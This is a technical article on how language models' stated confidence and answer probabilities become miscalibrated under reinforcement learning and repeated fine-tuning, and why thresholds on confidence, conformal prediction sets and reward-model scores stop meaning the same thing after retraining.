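A reward based on a proper scoring rule has its highest expected value when the model states the true probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that GRPO can produce severe overconfidence even with such a reward. Their models predicted the probability q of an uncertain event. The reward was log q if the event happened and log(1 − q) if it did not, which is the negative of the log loss.

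The researchers ran a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own event rate, and a minimal model that chose a prediction from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. They also ran an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a language model, predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect the activity of a group of genes in a cell. The outcomes came from laboratory data.

The study compared GRPO with PPO, with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward.

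| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

In the simulation, GRPO drove the prediction to 0.99 for every category with an event rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this, because all four algorithms predicted whether the event would happen about equally well.

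The division matters, for example, when an event has probability 0.7 and a group of predictions are all close to 0.7. Every prediction in the group is scored against the same single outcome.

1. If the event happens, slightly higher predictions earn more. The reward log q rises at a rate of 1/0.7 = 1.43.
2. If the event does not happen, higher predictions earn less. The reward log(1 − q) falls at a rate of 1/0.3 = 3.33.
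3. Without the division, the average effect of a higher prediction is 0.7 × 1.43 − 0.3 × 3.33 = 0. The larger penalty exactly makes up for being rarer, so the predictions stay at 0.7.
4. The standard deviation of the rewards in the group is proportional to the same rates, so it is also larger when the event does not happen. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss the same size. A prediction one standard deviation above the group's average now gets an advantage of about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not.
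5. The average advantage of that prediction is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so training raises the predictions.

The upward push continues as the predictions rise. Without the division, the reward would pull them back strongly at 0.9, since 0.7/0.9 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.2. With the division, the average advantage there is still 0.4. For an event with probability p, the average advantage is about 2p − 1 wherever the predictions are clustered, so training moves them to the top of the range if p is above 0.5 and to the bottom if p is below 0.5.

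This calculation assumes that the predictions are close together. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages numerically and found almost no distortion when predictions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the distortion grew as predictions became more concentrated. They saw a similar pattern with a reward based on the Brier score.

The gene experiment probably makes GRPO look worse than it would be in practice. The researchers evaluated all the algorithms at the same late stage of training, but GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall much earlier, and a developer would probably have stopped sooner. The other three algorithms used the same reward and produced well-calibrated predictions, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily destroy calibration. If the reward is for correctness alone, removing the division would not make stated confidence accurate, because the reward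 does not depend on the confidence the model states.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Chat models receive a conversation divided into user turns and assistant turns, and the assistant turns hold the model's own earlier responses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either an assistant turn or a user turn, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. On MMLU, the six open models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. For OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2, it was 11 points.

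In the MMLU test, the researchers inserted every option into the assistant turn, including options the model would not have chosen, so the models were more confident in answers that only looked like their own. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, with average differences of 10 points on school mathematics problems and 16.5 points on an open-ended version of MMLU. Calibration was generally worse for answers in the assistant turn. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, but they did not test this explanation or identify the stage of training that creates the effect.

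The meaning of a confidence score depends partly on the format of the request. A program that sends an answer back to the same model in a new user message will tend to receive lower scores than one that asks for a confidence in the same conversation as the answer, so a threshold chosen for one will be wrong for the other.

### A case study of six models

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether stated confidence distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Six models matched three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, a male aged 17, a female aged 28 and a male aged 45, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. The accuracy and average confidence below come from sessions in which the models had no information about where the texts came from. The correlations also include sessions with that information or with a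 hint.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Claude Fable 5 was the only model that was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation between confidence and correctness was indistinguishable from zero. The other three models were more confident when they were wrong, so sending their least confident matches to a reviewer would have caught fewer errors than choosing matches at random.

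The correlations come from a very narrow task. They draw on about 2,000 matches, but all of them use the same three texts, and the 17-year-old wrote the most formal one. A model that treats formal writing as a sign of age will be confidently wrong about that text every time. The correlations therefore mostly reflect how each model judges three unusual texts, and they may be quite different for other tasks. The significance tests also wrongly treat the three matches in a session as independent.

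A new version of a model can be better calibrated without its confidence becoming more useful. The average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 60 points above its accuracy, while the gap for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was 1 point. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence still didn't detectably help predict which matches were right.

### Calibration of recent models

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, has calibration figures for many models. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two creators, calculates these figures from the models' stated confidence and publishes them on its page *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy over bins, so it is at least as large as the ECE for the same bins. When the benchmark came out in early 2025, every tested model had a calibration error above 80%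 and an accuracy below 10%.

The figures have improved since then. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces results from Scale AI dated February 2026. Scale AI's page gives results for August 2025 without the models' names, but two of the accuracies match the ones a web article, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), reports for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Date of results | Accuracy | Calibration error |
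|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46% |

The calibration error of Google's models fell by 22 points, while their accuracy rose by 24. If a model is overconfident by a similar amount in every bin, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum is 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the newer model apparently answers more questions correctly but is about as confident as before. GPT-5 Pro, a variant of GPT-5, has almost the same calibration error as GPT-5. The lowest error on the August 2025 list was 34%, lower than any in the February table, so progress has not been steady.

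These figures probably overstate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions where it states 90% confidence. If someone keeps only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and it looks extremely overconfident. This selection most affects the models used as filters, but it probably also affects other models that make similar mistakes.

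Errors in the benchmark add to the problem. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 668 of the questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Accuracy averaged 7 to 10 points higher on the verified and revised version. On questions where the wording or the reference answer had been wrong, the average gain was 30 to 40 points. When the reference answer is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as a confident error, which inflates the model's calibration error.

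On other questions the same model can be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 stated too little confidence on all four types of question. It also found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. So a model's calibration on one benchmark is a poor guide to the right threshold for another task.

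More recent models still often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from six companies, counted 167 wrong answers. The models stated at least 80% confidence in 120 of these answers and less than 50% in only 15. Setting a confidence threshold requires knowing what share of confident answers are wrong, which these counts don't show.

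### Why stated confidence and answer probability disagree

A model's answer probability is p(y | x), the probability it assigns to answer y given prompt x. Its stated confidence is a number c that it draws in a separate prediction, from p(c | x, y), once the answer is in the text. Nothing in the model's design makes c equal to p(y | x).

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the larger instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model had an ECE on MMLU of 0.11 for answer probabilities and 0.41 for stated percentages. Part of the difference arises because the probabilities of the four options are shares of a single total, so raising one lowers the others. When the researchers asked the model about each option separately, the stated percentages did not have to add up to 100%. With the options in the assistant turn, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked.

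Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than answer probabilities, as Tian and colleagues found in 2023 for models trained with RLHF. One score therefore can't be converted to the other with a fixed correction.

Training can also change either stated confidence or answer probabilities while leaving the other largely unchanged. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model before and after training to state calibrated confidence. After training, the model stated much lower confidence in its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not fall. The paper's analysis of the model's internal state suggests that information about correctness was already present, and that training mainly changed how the last layers turned it into a number. By contrast, rewarding correct answers sharpens answer probabilities but puts no systematic pressure on stated confidence.

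Suppose a program accepts answers with an answer probability of at least 0.95, and answers at that threshold are right 95% of the time. The developer then switches to the model's stated confidence but keeps the threshold. If the model states 95% for most of its answers and only 75% of these are right, the program accepts them all, and a quarter of them are wrong. The developer cannot fix this by converting the old threshold, because answers with very different probabilities now have the same stated confidence. The developer has to set a new threshold using the stated confidences of answers labelled right or wrong, and there may be no threshold that selects a set that is 95% correct.

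## What successive rounds of fine-tuning do to calibration

The experiments described so far mostly compare a model before and after one round of training. Few studies have measured calibration over several rounds, and in the most detailed measurements it improves in some rounds and worsens in others. Theory predicts that, under certain conditions, each round of reward training raises confidence a little, which would make the error at a fixed threshold grow with each release.

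### When sharpening accumulates

Because training with a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the rewards, the effect of several rounds depends on which model serves as the reference. If each round takes the previous round's model, the rewards add up. After n rounds,

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp((r_1(y) + … + r_n(y))/β),

where π_0 is the original model and r_i is the expected reward in round i.

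In the earlier example, answer A is right 70% of the time, so the expected rewards of A and B differ by 0.4. If β = 0.4 and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, each round multiplies the odds of A by e, raising them from 2.33 to 6.34, 17.2 and then 46.9. If the reference is always the original model, every round has the same optimum, so the probability of A does not change after the first round.

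| | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, reference is the previous model | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Probability of A, reference is the original model | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Share right among answers scored 0.95, reference is the previous model | 95% | 80% | 71% | 65% |

The last row applies the same calculation to questions of every difficulty, assuming the original model was calibrated. The probability of A rises by less each round because it cannot exceed 1, but the log odds rise by the same amount.

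*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the general result in terms of a weaker penalty. If the earlier rounds reached their optima, resetting the reference every round gives the same optimum in round i as keeping the first reference and weakening the penalty to β/i. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start, so the training path matters as well as the optimum.

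Developers use both kinds of reference. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss and the model stops improving. The same penalty holds the probability of A at 0.86 in the example. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a single 360-step run replaced the reference every 192 steps, so sharpening could accumulate within what a developer would count as one round.

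A fixed reference gives less protection with GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses. As the model's answers become more uniform, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same difference in reward counts for more. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzed this for rewards of 0 and 1 with a fixed reference, and found that the optimum moves each time training draws fresh samples from the current model. If the process converges, the final success probability is higher than the original, and it is often 1 when the penalty for departing from the reference is weak.

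Applied to the example, Mroueh's method gives odds for A of

2.33·exp(0.4/(β·√(p(1 − p)))),

where p is the probability of A in the model that generated the latest samples. With β = 0.4, the probability goes from 0.70 to 0.95 and then above 0.99, even though the reference never changes. With β = 2, it settles at 0.79. These steps can all take place within one round.

Real training is less orderly. When Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate rose quickly to 100% on some questions and oscillated on others. The analysis also leaves out the clipping that GRPO normally uses to limit each update.

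The number of rounds alone does not determine how far a score has drifted. A later reward that favours B by the same 0.4 would cancel one round of sharpening. A supervised round on the same questions, with the right answers as targets, would at its optimum return the probability of A to 0.70, whatever that probability was before. If the later rounds concern other tasks, the formula predicts no change on these questions, because it assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so only an experiment can show how training on one task affects the others.

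### Prediction sets and coverage

The most extensive experiment of this kind measured *coverage*, a concept from conformal prediction. A conformal method gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and chooses the set so that it contains the right answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%. For a classification task, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take labelled questions that the model has not trained on, for example 199 of them. For each one, compute −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A high value means that the right answer surprised the model.
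2. Sort the 199 values and take the 180th smallest as the threshold q. In general, with n questions and a target of 90%, it is the value at position 0.9·(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new question, include every answer for which −log p is at most q.

The 90% guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, the value for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined order. The chance that it is among the first 180 is therefore 180/200 = 0.9. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

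But it requires the same model to have scored all 200 questions. Suppose q = 2.3, so that a set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.10. A model gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, so the set contains the first two. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01, so the set now contains only the first. The model's most probable answer is still the same, so its accuracy on this question hasn't changed. But if the second answer is correct, the set no longer contains it.

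A program might accept an answer automatically when the set has one member and send the question to a person when it has more. After the change, the program no longer sends this question to a person.

### Coverage over sequences of tasks

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five open models on one task after another and kept the old thresholds. The models were Pythia (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters), Llama-3 (1 and 8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The researchers used eight sequences of tasks. Two went through the tasks in GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are collections of language-understanding tests. Others moved from general questions to law, medicine or programming, from easier to harder exam questions, or from one news topic to another. The last sequence mixed several of these changes.

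Each step applied supervised fine-tuning to the previous step's model, using 10,000 examples. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the model's parameters. They treat programming separately because its answers are free text and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Averaged over the seven other sequences and the five models, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) fell by 20.6 percentage points from a target of 90%, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points. For Llama-3 8B on the GLUE sequence, coverage fell from 92% to 61%, while accuracy fell by only 3 points. The abstract reports an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, but the average calculated from the published results for individual models and sequences is about 4.

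Llama-3 8B lost the most coverage on average, 24.6 points, but the smallest model, Pythia-410M, lost 20.7, more than either of the two next-smallest models. These results only partly fit Shihab and colleagues' suggestion that larger models lose more coverage because their probabilities are more concentrated, so small parameter changes move their scores further. On the news sequence, Pythia-410M lost 17 points of coverage, more than any other model. The researchers present this as a case where the effect is small, but the ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss was low only because the model also lost more accuracy.

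### Drift on individual tasks

The detailed results for Pythia-1.4B on the GLUE sequence, which come from one training run, show that coverage does not decline steadily. The researchers set a threshold for each task before any fine-tuning and reused it after every step. The columns are in training order, and the last row is a simple average.

| Task tested | Before | After SST-2 | After MRPC | After CoLA | After MNLI | After QNLI | After RTE |
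|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
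| RTE (inference) | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Coverage on MNLI fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after the model learned sentiment classification, an unrelated task. It then went to 0.70, 0.67, 0.97, 0.80 and 1.00. An operator who checked only after the second or fourth step would have seen a much smaller average problem than one who checked after the first or third.

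High coverage in the later columns isn't necessarily good, because a set that contains every possible label always includes the right answer. Shihab and colleagues do not report how large the sets were, so on a task with two labels, coverage of 1.00 could mean that the model has become excellent or that every set now contains both labels.

The largest falls in coverage were also on tasks that the model could not do. Before training, its accuracy on MNLI was 30%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. On QNLI and RTE, which have two labels each, it scored 39% and 49%. Accuracy that starts near chance has little room to fall, so we can learn little from its stability during the first step. SST-2 was the only task on which the model began with good accuracy, at 80%. Coverage there stayed within two points of its starting value at every step except after MNLI, when it fell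 to 0.75. Even that fall would have more than doubled the share of sets that miss the right answer.

The published figures also conflict. Average coverage was higher at the end of this run (0.93) than at the start, but the three-run summary lists a 15-point loss for the same model at the end of the same sequence. For both figures to be right, the other two runs must have gone very differently from this one, which the researchers call representative. There seems to be no independent replication so far. It is plausible that old thresholds can fail badly after supervised fine-tuning, and the detailed table supports this, but the average of 20.6 points is less certain.

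### Changes in the model and changes in the data

Coverage can fall because the model has changed or because the questions have. Shihab and colleagues separate the two by considering the new model on the old questions. Let F(model, data) be the share of questions whose right answer has −log p at or below the old threshold, which is the coverage. Then

F(old, old) − F(new, new) = [F(old, old) − F(new, old)] + [F(new, old) − F(new, new)].

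The first bracket is the model term, and the second is the data term. Suppose coverage was 0.90, and the new model covers 0.70 of the old questions and 0.65 of the questions that now arrive. The model term is then 20 points, and the data term is 5. To measure both terms, a developer needs to score the old labelled questions again with the new model, along with some new labelled ones.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the loss:

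loss of coverage ≤ M·L·d(old model, new model) + TV(old data, new data).

Here d is the distance between the two sets of parameters, L is the most that −log p can change per unit of distance, and M is the highest density of scores near the threshold. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations of questions assign to the same event. The limit depends on how far the new model is from the old one, not on the sequence of training steps between them, so coverage can recover if later training moves the model back toward the old one. This fits the irregular pattern in the table. The limit is hard to use for prediction because nobody knows L for a large network.

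Across the results for Pythia-1.4B on GLUE, the change in accuracy explained 18% of the variance in coverage drift, while the shift in the whole distribution of scores explained 89%. The researchers measured this shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions.

The 89% is less surprising than it looks, because the change in coverage and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance are bound to be related. Coverage is the height of the cumulative distribution at the threshold, so a change in coverage is the gap between the two distributions at that point. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap at any point. Using the distance to detect a change in coverage saves no work, because computing it requires the scores of right answers, and anyone who has those can calculate coverage directly.

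The 18% figure is more useful. A developer who checks only accuracy after each round will miss most changes in coverage, although accuracy varied too little in this experiment to have predicted much. The researchers conclude that change in the model was the main cause of the drift. For any one task this was true by design, because its test questions stayed the same and so the data term was zero.

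### Preventing forgetting does not preserve coverage

A model that learns new tasks often gets worse at old ones, and researchers have developed many methods to prevent this. Shihab and colleagues tried ten of them with Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence. Four show the range of results:

| Method | Accuracy lost (points) | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.3 | 33.1 |
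| Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that matter for old tasks | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| PackNet, which reserves a share of the parameters for each task | 3.5 | 30.2 |
| CODA-Prompt, which learns additional prompts for new tasks | 2.0 | 22.9 |
| Experience replay, which mixes 5% of old training examples into new training | 1.7 | 22.8 |

Experience replay prevented about 80% of the accuracy loss but only about 30% of the coverage loss. None of the ten methods brought the coverage loss below 22 points. These methods are designed to keep the model's answers right, and an answer can stay right while its probability moves between 0.60 and 0.90. Replaying old examples pushes the probabilities on old tasks towards the right answers, but it does not hold them at the values they had when the thresholds were chosen. Refitting the thresholds for each task removed nearly all of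 the coverage loss, so the trained models could still produce prediction sets with the intended coverage.

### Training on a model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the log loss pulls answer probabilities towards the true frequencies if the targets are a fair sample of right answers. Many self-improvement methods choose their targets differently. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program keeps those that reach the right answer, and the model trains on them. The improved model then writes the solutions for the next round.

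This filtering sharpens probabilities in much the same way as a reward. On the questions where A is right 70% of the time, suppose that the model answers A with probability p. Of all its answers, the program keeps a share 0.7·p that are A and a share 0.3·(1 − p) that are B. Training on them with log loss gives a new probability of

0.7·p / (0.7·p + 0.3·(1 − p)).

The odds of A therefore grow by a factor of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 in every round. Starting from p = 0.70, three rounds give 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97. In each round, the log loss correctly fits the model to its training sample, but the model has already tilted that sample towards A. Keeping at most one correct solution per question would weaken the effect.

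Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, measured the calibration of six models before and after three rounds of STaR on competition-style mathematics problems. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence. The calculation above uses the probability of the answer itself, so these results do not test it directly.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
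|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 3.5% | 0.841, 0.838 | 0.525, 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 7.4% | 0.376, 0.382 | 0.555, 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 13.5% | 0.496, 0.494 | 0.544, 0.570 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 38.2% | 0.101, 0.124 | 0.408, 0.430 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 43.2% | 0.093, 0.273 | 0.676, 0.765 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 49.5% | 0.196, 0.179 | 0.727, 0.710 |

Yeom and colleagues' figures clearly show STaR making confidence less reliable for only one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B, although they write that it does so consistently. ECE hardly changed for the three Llama models, perhaps because they solved so few problems that there was little to train on. Their accuracy hardly changed either. Qwen-3-8B became more accurate and slightly better calibrated. AUROC improved for four models and declined for two.

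Even for Qwen-3-4B, whether calibration improved or worsened depended on the questions. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems not used for training, its ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The model was right on 85% of these problems before STaR, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of the initial ECE, and most of it must have been underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both results, since it would reduce the error where the model is usually right and increase it where the model is usually wrong. If so, the same three rounds could make a confidence threshold safer for some users and more dangerous for others.

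The researchers' own method, EPICAR, also trains the model to judge whether its solutions are correct by answering "yes" or "no". After three rounds, AUROC was higher than at the start for all six models, while ECE fell for three and rose for the other three. Repeated training on a model's own output can therefore improve the ranking of answers by confidence even when the confidence values become less well calibrated. The paper gives results only for the end of training, so it is unclear whether the changes built up gradually or happened in the first round, though it says that performance and calibration typically stabilise after the third round.

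### Rounds of revision without training

Some self-improvement happens without changing the model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models answer MMLU questions, criticise their own answers and revise them, repeating the process for five rounds. The models were Llama-2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They calculated confidence from token probabilities.

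The researchers report that the ECE generally rose as the revisions went on. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first. For Llama-2-7B, part of the increase came from its accuracy falling as it revised its answers. A confidence threshold chosen on a model's first answers can therefore be wrong for its revised ones.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model once, on examples of self-correction, before the revisions began. After this fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had higher accuracy and a lower ECE than the untuned model with the same simple prompts. The DeepSeek-trained model, after the same fine-tuning, had the lowest accuracy of all the methods and one of the highest calibration errors. The researchers suggest that the examples did not suit a model that had already learned to reason in another way.

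Correcting the confidence once, before the revisions, did not keep it calibrated. For Llama-2-7B, it led to a higher ECE than revision with no correction. The paper's abstract recommends a correction after every round, but in its results section, a single correction after the last round gave the lowest ECE.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers widely use several rounds of RLHF or DPO, but published studies that track calibration across those rounds are hard to find. A likely reason, offered by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, is that training optimises what developers measure, and developers generally do not measure calibration.

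The closest study is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). They put a small language model through four rounds of RLHF, retraining the reward model each time and using a larger reward model in place of human judges. They measured response quality, as scored by the larger model, but not whether the language model's confidence matched its accuracy. Quality rose over the rounds, but for most methods the gains became small after the third.

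Wolf and colleagues compared starting each round from the latest model with going back to the supervised model and training it afresh with the newest reward model. Going back also resets the reference, so the probabilities sharpen from the same starting point in every round rather than building on earlier sharpening. They found this option robust, though it limited how far the model could optimise the reward. They warn that continuing from the latest model can lead to entropy collapse, in which the model concentrates its probability on so few responses that later rounds have little effect.

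Their penalty was very weak, with β = 0.0001. At that value, the optimum of even a single round puts almost all the probability on the response with the highest reward, and in practice the length of training limits the sharpening. Several rounds of such training, each starting from the latest version of the model, may resemble one long round more than the separate steps in the calculation with β = 0.4. Testing that calculation would require training the same model for several rounds, once with a moving reference and once with a fixed one, and scoring the same labelled questions after each round.

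## Why reward-model scores have no fixed meaning

A reward-model score of 3.2 has no true value to compare it with, whereas a stated probability can be compared with a true frequency. The standard training method depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give the same response very different scores.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

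Reward models usually learn from labelled pairs of responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training lowers the log loss of this prediction. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

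Suppose a new version of the reward model adds a number c(x) to every score for prompt x. The difference between two responses is then

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The added number cancels, so the loss is the same for every choice of c(x), even if c(x) differs from prompt to prompt. In this invented example, the new version subtracts 1.5 from the scores for the first prompt and adds 1.0 to the scores for the second:

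| Prompt | Response | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | B | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | C | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | D | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Both versions predict that people prefer A to B with probability 0.77 and C to D with probability 0.82. But a program that keeps responses scoring at least 3.0 keeps only A under the old version and only C under the new one. No single new threshold can restore the old decisions, because c(x) varies between prompts and has changed how responses to different prompts rank against each other. If c(x) were the same for all prompts, moving the threshold would be enough.

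Something other than the preferences must therefore set the zero point. If the reward model's last layer adds a constant to every score, the loss leaves that constant at its initial value. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments on iterated RLHF, each round's reward model started with a new, randomly initialised output layer.

The loss only loosely constrains the spread of the scores. If people prefer one response 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. But when each pair has only one label, a reward model that fits the label can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap. The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. Longer training can therefore spread the scores further apart. Wolf and colleagues trained their reward models for five passes over the data, while Meta used a single pass for its Llama 2 chat models.

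Developers also change the loss. Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference, making the loss −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m) for a preferred response y₁, and used a larger m when annotators had found the difference between the responses clearer. If people choose one response in a pair 70% of the time, a margin of 1 raises the score difference that minimizes the expected loss from 0.85 to 1.43, even though the preferences are the same.

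### Differences between models and prompts

Published reward models use very different scales. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used reward models to score sentences about people in various occupations, changing only the pronoun. The average absolute difference per occupation between the scores for the female and male versions was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM.

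If both models used the same scale, these figures would mean that Eurus-RM-7B was more than 10,000 times as biased as ArmoRM. The models are much closer when we ignore the scale and count how often each one scored the female version higher, which was in about 65% of pairs for Eurus-RM-7B and about 51% for ArmoRM. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that one can compare score differences within a model but not between models.

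Scores are also hard to compare between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people had rated for helpfulness. It estimates that differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but about none of the variance in the human ratings. The models therefore scored responses to some prompts higher than responses to others, even though people found them about equally helpful on average.

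They also tested a fixed threshold, chosen to keep the top 30% of responses to half the prompts in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset. On the other half, it kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of this increase may be justified, because HelpSteer2 contains different responses, which may be better. A threshold chosen to limit the share of poor responses gave more consistent results. For four of the six models, the share of accepted responses rated below 2 out of 4 stayed within five percentage points of its original value.

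Retraining also changes the preferences. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings, the new versions ranked 15% to 19% of response pairs differently from the originals. The usual tests of reward models would detect this only if accuracy changed, and would miss a change in c(x).

One part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests more than ranking. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it checks whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them would not change the result, because the test compares only the relative sizes of the gaps.

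### The safety threshold in Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 gives a well-documented example of a fixed threshold on a reward-model score. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then combined them when it trained the chat model with PPO:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as a safety prompt, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the reward came from the safety model.
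- Otherwise, the reward came from the helpfulness model.

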